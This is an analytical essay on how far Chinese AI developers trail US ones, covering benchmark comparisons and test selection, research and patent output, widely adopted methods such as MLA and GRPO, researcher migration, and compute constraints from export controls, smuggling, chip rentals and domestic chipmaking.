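The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test, as CAISI's own results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 show.

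| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
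| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The mathematics tests are saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. A much better model could score only a few points more, so these tests can no longer measure how far apart the leaders are. The gap averages four points across the first six rows and 35 points across the last three.

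Saturation doesn't explain everything, because both models still had plenty of room to improve on FrontierScience. Another possible cause is tuning to public tests. Developers can see the questions, or buy training material that closely resembles them, and raise a model's score by more than its general ability. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, says many laboratories routinely buy data for the benchmarks where they are behind. It also suggests that the model GLM-5.3 is good at a narrower range of tasks than the leading US models. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder on the public ones.

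V4 Pro's low score on PortBench is not good evidence that Chinese firms tune their models to public tests more than American firms do. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs from one language to another. That seems to fit the tuning explanation, but OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, scoring 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, or OpenAI may also tune its models to public tests.

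### Who chooses the tests

Chinese developers usually report a smaller gap than outside testers find. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both less than three months old, while CAISI found it similar to a model released six months earlier. Both could be right, because Z.ai compared coding and CAISI compared overall ability.

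There is no sign that DeepSeek made up its numbers. CAISI repeated one of the company's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. But DeepSeek had mostly reported tests on which V4 Pro did well. A developer's own choice of tests can still be informative. Moonshot published 35 benchmark comparisons for Kimi K3, and scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of them.

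Outside testers have interests too. The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". An agency with that job might like to find an American lead, but it might also want the Chinese threat to look serious. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which limited its freedom to favor either conclusion, and Epoch's scores for V4 Pro roughly match CAISI's. But outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI hasn't released it.

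Testers also have to decide how much to spend on each task. They usually let models think for as long as possible, so the scores show the best the models can do without accounting for cost. On the Artificial Analysis index in August, Claude Opus 5 scored three points higher than GLM-5.3 but cost $2.34 per task, compared with $0.68. A comparison at equal cost could show a smaller gap, or none. This matters for any definition of human-level AI that limits running costs.

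### Models that no ranking includes

Public rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the gap. For example, Epoch's data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is listed as unreleased and has no ECI score.

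Chinese firms could also be holding back strong models, but this would cancel out the bias only if those models were as far ahead of their public ones as American firms' unreleased models are of theirs. That seems unlikely because DeepSeek and Moonshot build much of their reputation on releasing their best work, although no public test can rule it out.

Release dates also don't show when a firm first had a capability. If an American firm spends four months testing a model before release and a Chinese firm spends one, the Chinese firm is three months further behind than the release dates suggest. If the Chinese firm tests for longer, the gap is smaller than the dates suggest. When human-level AI is close, a difference of a few months could determine who reaches it first.

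### Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and early measurements disagreed about how it compared with US models. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (the parts of websites and apps that users see), as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day. But seven US models released by 16 July score higher than Kimi K3 on the ECI. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind on cyber tasks.

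ABC News reported that by 15 September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking. But a rank doesn't show how far ahead the other models are. In August, just three points had separated Kimi K3 from Claude Opus 5. When scores are this close, a few slightly better releases can push a model down several places. Kimi K3's ECI score is 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7, and more than a dozen US models have scores within that range, so its exact rank among them means very little.

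The size of the gap also depends on the date. On Epoch's September scores, the best US model led the best Chinese one by 3 points when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The lead was nearly 11 points in late April 2026, just after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, and 5 points in mid-July, just after the release of Kimi K3. The gap therefore roughly halved between April and July 2026, but it was still wider than in January 2025.

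### What the measures agree on

A US model ranks first on every broad measure, and US models have led the ECI at every date since 2023. Chinese models have led on particular tests, as Kimi K3 did in front-end coding, but not on general ability. Recent estimates all put the lag at nine months or less, well below the 14 months of early 2024.

Studies differ on whether Chinese firms are still catching up. UK AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch found that the average lag of open-weight models had grown slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. CAISI has compared the two countries' models on cyber skills since early 2025, and The Decoder describes both trend lines as rising, with China's consistently below the US line.

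Chinese models consistently come closest to US models when people vote on short answers or when the questions are public and familiar. They are furthest behind on private tests, unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks such as attacking a network. Human-level AI would have to handle unfamiliar problems and long projects, so a 3% gap on LiveBench probably makes Chinese firms look closer to building it than they are.

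## Does China's research output show that it leads in ideas?

A country can be behind on today's models and still be ahead on the ideas that will shape later ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that "China leads in research, while the U.S. leads in notable model development". China does lead in papers and patents, but the methods that made today's frontier models possible came mostly from US firms, and the best-known Chinese methods mainly make such models cheaper to train and run.

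The revised edition of the report gives these figures:

| Measure | China | United States | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2024 |
| Share of citations to AI publications | 20.6% | 12.6% | 2024 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 41 | 46 | 2024 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 74.2% | 12.1% | 2024 |
| Share of citations to AI patents | 29.8% | 51.9% | 2010–24 |
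| Notable AI models | 35 | 59 | 2025 |

### Papers

Stanford HAI takes its publication data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and uses software to pick out the English-language papers about AI. A paper counts once for each country where an author has an affiliation. The catalogue lists no country for 39% of the 2024 papers. If those papers are excluded, China's share is about 29% and the US share 12%. China's share of all AI papers is probably higher still, because the count leaves out papers in Chinese.

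Press accounts sometimes give different figures. The Next Web (2026) gave China's share as 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patents, which match the figures in the previous year's edition of the index.

The number of papers is a poor measure of ideas because a routine paper counts as much as a breakthrough. Citations are somewhat better. The United States has a much larger share of citations than of papers, while China's two shares are close. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average US paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper, though this estimate is rough because the data omit some countries.

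China's citation total also depends heavily on Chinese scientists citing one another. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) compared how often scientists cite work from their own country with how often they would if they cited each country in proportion to its size. China had the largest home bias of any major country, in nearly every field. After correcting for this bias, the paper ranked China fourth in science, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. It studied science in general, so the correction for AI could be larger or smaller.

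China is catching up in the 100 most-cited papers of each year, which are a better guide to influential ideas. Between 2021 and 2024, the number with a US author fell from 64 to 46, while the number with a Chinese author rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers on the 2024 list. If at least six of those had no author from the mainland or the United States, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead. The list may change as newer papers collect citations.

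### Patents

China accounted for about 98,000 of the 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. But Chinese firms have had reasons to patent minor ideas. For years, local governments paid them to file. In January 2021, the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by that June and to phase out the remaining patent subsidies by 2025. Patents can also help firms qualify as high-technology enterprises, which pay a lower rate of corporate tax.

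Other inventors seem to make less use of Chinese AI patents than of US ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that 44% of Chinese AI patents had not been cited by a later patent ten years after publication, compared with 19% of US ones.

However, comparing patents by citations favours the United States. Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, and US applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, so US patents have more chances to be cited. The citation totals also go back to 2010, which favours older patents, and the US share of new AI patents peaked in 2015. The US lead in patent citations is therefore probably smaller than it looks, but China's lead in patent numbers is still weak evidence of better ideas.

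### Notable models

The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or attracting many citations. It counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author who works at an institution there.

Most press accounts reported 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's first edition had those numbers because it used Epoch AI's list from 12 February 2026. The revised edition uses the list from 22 April, after Epoch AI had added nine US models and five Chinese ones. The ratio of US to Chinese models is about the same in both editions.

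The Next Web also reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before, yet the first edition describes a decline in new releases in every major region. The discrepancy probably arose because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so the count for 2024 had risen since Stanford HAI last published it. Counts from different editions aren't comparable.

Having more notable models also doesn't mean having more new ideas. Alibaba had 11 models on the 2025 list and DeepSeek had four, but DeepSeek's methods have probably had more influence on other developers.

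### What US firms keep to themselves

All these measures miss unpublished work. Industry produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, but papers written by industry alone fell from 19 of the 100 most cited in 2022 to six in 2024. Secrecy does not explain all of that drop, because the count excludes papers that firms write with universities. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, one more than the total for industry alone.

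The leading US laboratories publish less than they used to. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying papers on strategically important generative AI, sometimes for six months. OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training such models.

This makes China look better in any comparison of published research. US firms may have discovered equivalents of some Chinese methods first and kept them secret.

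### Chinese methods that others use

A more direct test is whose methods other developers have adopted. One of the best Chinese examples is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024. MLA, which grew out of one young researcher's personal interest, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to use information from earlier text. For each earlier token, it computes a key, which helps determine whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts they can fill a chip's memory.

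In DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models, each layer has 128 heads, and each key and value consists of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would have to store this many numbers for every token in every layer:

2 × 128 heads × 128 numbers = 32,768

MLA stores only 576 numbers. Of these, 512 are a compressed summary that can replace all the keys and values, and 64 help track the token's position. Google researchers had already published a simpler method in 2023, in which groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, it would store 2,048 numbers, about three and a half times as many as MLA.

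Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, and the French firm Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use Google's shortcut instead of MLA. Outsiders can't tell whether the closed American models use MLA or something better.

DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from February 2024, has spread further. It simplifies reinforcement learning. In the older method, which OpenAI published in 2017, developers train a second network, called a value model, alongside the main one. The value model predicts how well an answer will score, and training encourages answers that beat the prediction. But the value model is often as large as the main model, so it uses a lot of memory and compute.

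GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the training software compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives eight answers. The two correct ones score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

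DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1. Mistral then used a version of it for its Magistral reasoning models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, used one for Olmo 3. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3 but found it unstable for very large models and proposed a replacement. Researchers in Amsterdam had suggested the central idea in 2019, that a model's other answers could provide the baseline. DeepSeek made it work for reasoning in large language models and published the method.

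Moonshot's work on linear attention is more ambitious, but its influence is harder to establish. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. However, a fixed-size summary has to lose some detail, which may turn out to be important.

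Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released in October 2025, gives the model finer control over which information it discards. It also keeps one MLA layer for every three linear layers, so that the model can still retrieve exact details. Moonshot reported that this design cut the memory needed to store earlier text by up to 75% and made the model up to six times faster on texts of a million tokens.

Researchers in Switzerland proposed linear attention for transformers in 2020, and Moonshot built on a more recent version from MIT and Nvidia. Alibaba used that version in a model a month before Kimi Linear came out. Chinese firms also disagree about whether the approach is ready. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had built large models with linear attention, but went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model that same October because linear attention did worse on complex reasoning.

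These inventions are evidence that Chinese firms do more than copy. But they are all ways to build better or cheaper language models. The argument for a Chinese win through creativity depends on a Chinese firm replacing the current method, and nobody has yet shown that any of these inventions can replace it.

### Where the biggest ideas came from

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) praises MLA and GRPO as signs of "great research taste", but credits Google and OpenAI with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

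Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer uses attention to process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Scaling laws describe how a model improves as developers give it more parameters, data and compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve:

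error ∝ compute^−0.05

Under this formula, ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11%. Because this improvement was predictable, firms could justify spending far more on a training run before they knew what the model could do.

Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1, to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. R1 followed o1, GRPO modifies OpenAI's earlier training method, and MLA improves the transformer.

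Sorting ideas by country is crude, though, because China and the US could each claim some of the same discoveries. Baidu, a Chinese firm, published evidence of smooth scaling in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI did, but the work came from its laboratory in California. In 2015, four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections, which let information skip past layers. These connections made very deep networks practical, and transformers depend on them.

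### Less creativity or less compute?

One explanation for the American record is that the richest laboratories could run the most experiments. Epoch AI points out that laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and that the firms that developed the most important methods also had the most compute. It acknowledges in a note that some of those methods may not have needed much compute.

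The transformer certainly didn't take much compute to develop. Google trained the larger of the two models in the original paper on eight chips in three and a half days, which many universities could have afforded. Google may have had more room for failed attempts along the way, but US export controls can't have held Chinese firms back, because the controls began five years later. Scaling laws were also published before the controls began. A shortage of compute better explains why Chinese firms didn't develop reasoning models first, since OpenAI needed a very strong model to start from and a lot of reinforcement learning.

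The older record fits the complaint of some Chinese researchers that their industry preferred to follow proven ideas. But it is weak evidence about the present, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023. Since then, US and Chinese firms have each produced widely used methods. The largest advance, reasoning models, came from a US firm, but one advance is not enough to show which country is more creative now.

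Scarce compute seems to affect what Chinese firms invent. MLA saves memory, GRPO removes a network from training, and Kimi Linear processes long texts with less compute. Epoch AI suggests that firms with little compute have more reason to gamble on unusual methods that save it, while a failed gamble wastes more resources at a firm with larger training runs. This incentive could eventually lead a Chinese firm to a more radical method.

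### The people behind the ideas

Many of the researchers behind American AI ideas first studied in China. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, looked at researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and counted them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. Of this group, 47% had a first degree from China and 18% from the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

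Most Chinese AI researchers who move to the US seem to stay. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing research at US institutions. But counting those who return may understate their value to Chinese firms, because even one researcher, such as Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, can bring knowledge of how a frontier laboratory works.

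Higher pay is one reason for AI researchers to stay in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower prices. Senior researchers can earn far more, and US firms often hire them away from one another.

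A Chinese firm may not need to win these people back. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at a US institution, and most of those had since returned to China. China can therefore train researchers who invent methods that the rest of the world adopts, even though many of its best graduates go abroad.

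The United States may also be becoming less attractive to AI researchers. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The country still gains more of them than it loses. The dataset leaves out talent in China, so it doesn't show whether more Chinese researchers are staying at home. If they are, it may take years to affect where new methods come from, because most of the Chinese researchers already in American laboratories have shown little sign of leaving.

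## How much computing power can Chinese firms use?

A Chinese laboratory can keep using Nvidia chips it bought before US rules covered them, import chips licensed by the US government, buy smuggled chips, rent chips in other countries, or use Chinese-made chips. Nobody has published a reliable total for all five sources. Available estimates of US compute range from five to 100 times China's, and ten times seems a reasonable guess for the leading laboratories. Some Chinese firms depended heavily on renting chips abroad, which the US government moved to stop in November 2026.

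### Chips that Chinese firms bought legally

The first broad US controls, in October 2022, banned AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. The US government banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which has plenty of memory but a much slower processor, so it is better for running models than for training them.

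Chinese firms kept the chips they already had when US export controls began. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by then. These chips still work, but they make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year as newer chips get faster.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper series, is two generations behind the company's newest chips, the Rubin series. The formal rule followed in January 2026. It capped shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers and required the chips to be tested in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

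Beijing then held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, because it wants Chinese firms to rely less on US technology. In early November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Later that month, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia did not say why it had stopped.

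These figures don't fit together well. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market in October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. That is enough for several firms to get 10,000 each, but not for 600,000 more in Hong Kong. Perhaps nobody had paid for those yet, or the anonymous sources behind the larger figure were wrong. Either way, licensed sales were tiny by American standards. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the same quarter, about 45 times as much.

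Chinese firms may also gain computing power from weaker graphics cards that US rules allow. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If the cards arrive, the firms could use them to serve customers and keep their better chips for training.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually send chips through companies in other countries. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes one alleged scheme that sent $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies sending any to China.

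The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the most advanced chips get through, such as Nvidia's B300s, which recently turned up in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

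But smuggling is an expensive way to build a large cluster. At October's price of $112,500 per chip, 100,000 H200s would cost over $11 billion. The price also suggests that smugglers can't meet the demand.

### Rented chips

Renting chips was easier, because the controls restricted where chips could go and who could own them, but not who could use them over the internet. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of that expansion to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

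The US Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Within that limit, a Chinese firm could still rent enough for small experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model such as Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for US companies.

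Data centres that already serve Chinese firms have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the department will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The effect therefore depends on how many licences the department grants and how well it can check who is using a distant data centre.

Moonshot may suffer most from losing overseas compute, because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the usual six months between major releases to 12 or more. The same person said that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.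 Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe.

Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late. A source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond, but that better American defences against distillation were already holding it up. So only part of the delay can be attributed to limited access to chips.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's annual revenue from licensed sales to China, at their last quarterly rate. This suggests that Chinese firms got much more computing power from renting than from licensed imports, although some of the chips in the forecast would have served customers from other countries.

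US firms may get some of the chips that Chinese firms lose. Data centres in Asia are trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7% in November, to $7.19 an hour, according to a start-up that is building an exchange for compute. But the price had begun to fall in October, before the rule.

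### Why China can't make enough chips

Chinese-made chips would free firms from US licensing. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the main short-term obstacle was a lack of factory capacity for advanced chips.

Chinese firms' computing power is limited largely by a shortage of lithography machines. These machines project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch the pattern into the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, so more transistors fit on each chip. The best machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. US-led export controls bar ASML from selling them to China, so SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has to use older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength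 of 193 nanometres.

SMIC can print finer patterns with DUV machines by splitting each pattern into several simpler ones and printing them one after another. This takes longer, and every additional step may introduce a defect. If each step leaves 99% of chips undamaged, 74% still work after 30 steps, but only 55% after 60. The factory therefore gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and each chip costs more.

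AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. To generate each token for a single user, an AI chip must read all the parameters it is using from this memory. If these take up 40 gigabytes and the memory can deliver four terabytes a second, the chip can't generate more than 100 tokens a second, however fast its processor is.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because manufacturers must connect stacked layers through thousands of tiny holes, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the market. The United States brought HBM under its export controls in December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). Chinese chipmakers need both processors and memory, so a shortage of either limits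 how many AI chips they can make.

Chan says that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. But Chan thinks the EUV machine is probably years away from commercial use.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

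| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at low precision | 2 petaflops | 35–50 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2–22 TB/s |

Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 18 to 25 times as fast at calculation as Huawei's chip and has about five times the memory bandwidth. Huawei's chip is therefore closer to Rubin on tasks limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating text for one user, than on training.

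Huawei also makes too few chips to close the gap. Chan says Huawei expects to produce 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but slower memory. In total peak speed, these chips would equal about 375,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which date from 2022, or 30,000 to 43,000 Rubins. Another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips, and SemiAnalysis found that it beat a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. However, Chan notes that Huawei's systems use more energy for the same work.

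Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without too many failures. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the model and Huawei chips to run it.

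Chinese hardware seems to have improved since then. Meituan reportedly trained LongCat 2.0 without Nvidia chips in 2026. DeepSeek is also adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which is a large job because most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's platform.

### How large is the total gap?

Lin Junyang of Alibaba said at a conference that US compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. This was his impression, not a measurement, and it isn't clear what he was comparing. In ChinaTalk's translation, he compares US compute with "ours", which could mean China's or Alibaba's. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) says he compared US laboratories with Chinese ones.

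Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. But MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups. ByteDance and Alibaba can afford far more compute, so the comparison probably overstates the gap between the best-equipped US and Chinese firms.

A national comparison gives a smaller ratio. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only a small part of the world's AI compute and counted computers by location, so the chips that ByteDance rented in Malaysia didn't count as Chinese.

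Spending plans suggest that the ratio may grow. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, an average of $163 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Not all of this money will go to AI chips, and the cloud companies rent some of their chips to foreign customers.

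The gap in private investment is even larger, at 23 to one in the AI Index figures for 2025. But this ratio is a worse guide to compute because it leaves out what companies like Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the overall compute gap had stayed about the same. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the following two or three years, because US firms were building enormous data centres while Chinese firms faced export controls and slow domestic production. The US has since restricted overseas rentals.

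### What a shortage cuts first

MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. At a company with many customers, such as Alibaba, serving those customers can take most of the compute.

When a firm runs short of chips, experiments are easier to postpone than other work, because the firm can't easily stop serving paying customers and a half-finished training run is worth very little. Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, 15 to train its next model and 25 for experiments. If it loses 20 units and takes them all from experiments, a 20% loss of total compute cuts the compute for experiments by 80%, from 25 units to five.

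This is a serious problem for the argument that a Chinese firm will find a better method first. But Chinese firms can use most of any additional compute for experiments, so the 3 million graphics cards could matter for research even if nobody trains a frontier model on them.

Open-weight releases may also help, because other companies that run DeepSeek's models on their own chips take over some of the work of serving users. But DeepSeek earns less from those users, so it has less money for chips.

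### Electricity and idle data centres

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster. At the AGI-Next summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent called electricity and infrastructure strong Chinese advantages, but said the main bottlenecks were software and chip production, especially lithography.

Cheap electricity saves little money compared with the price of chips. A chip that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at eight cents each. Even if electricity were free, the yearly saving would be less than 1% of the $112,500 that an H200 costs on China's unofficial market.

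The amount of electricity available matters more than its price. With plenty of power, Chinese firms can run large numbers of inefficient Huawei chips, but only as many as they can get. If US firms have to wait years to connect new data centres to the grid, some of their chips could sit unused while China catches up.

China also has underused data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments and inexperienced companies had rushed to build it, often in remote places or with unsuitable equipment. A laboratory can't easily train a frontier model on different kinds of chips spread across several cities. The price of an H200 server also tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that China no longer had many good chips to spare.

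### Do the controls work?

Supporters of export controls say the controls slow Chinese AI. Critics say they push China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually make the controls useless. Chan thinks both are right, because the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

Prices and the behavior of firms are good evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI development. Firms wouldn't pay $112,500 for an old Nvidia chip if Huawei offered a good substitute. Moonshot expects its releases to take twice as long without overseas compute, and Lin and other Chinese researchers have complained about shortages. Critics reply that Chinese models have stayed only months behind anyway, but nobody knows whether they would have caught up without the controls.

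The evidence that controls speed up self-sufficiency is more mixed. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. But the Chinese share can rise even if Chinese firms make no more chips. For example, if they sell 10 chips and Nvidia sells 90, their share is 10%. If the controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 14, the Chinese share rises to 42%, even though China gets 24 chips instead of 100. Chinese production has grown, but the market share doesn't show by how much.

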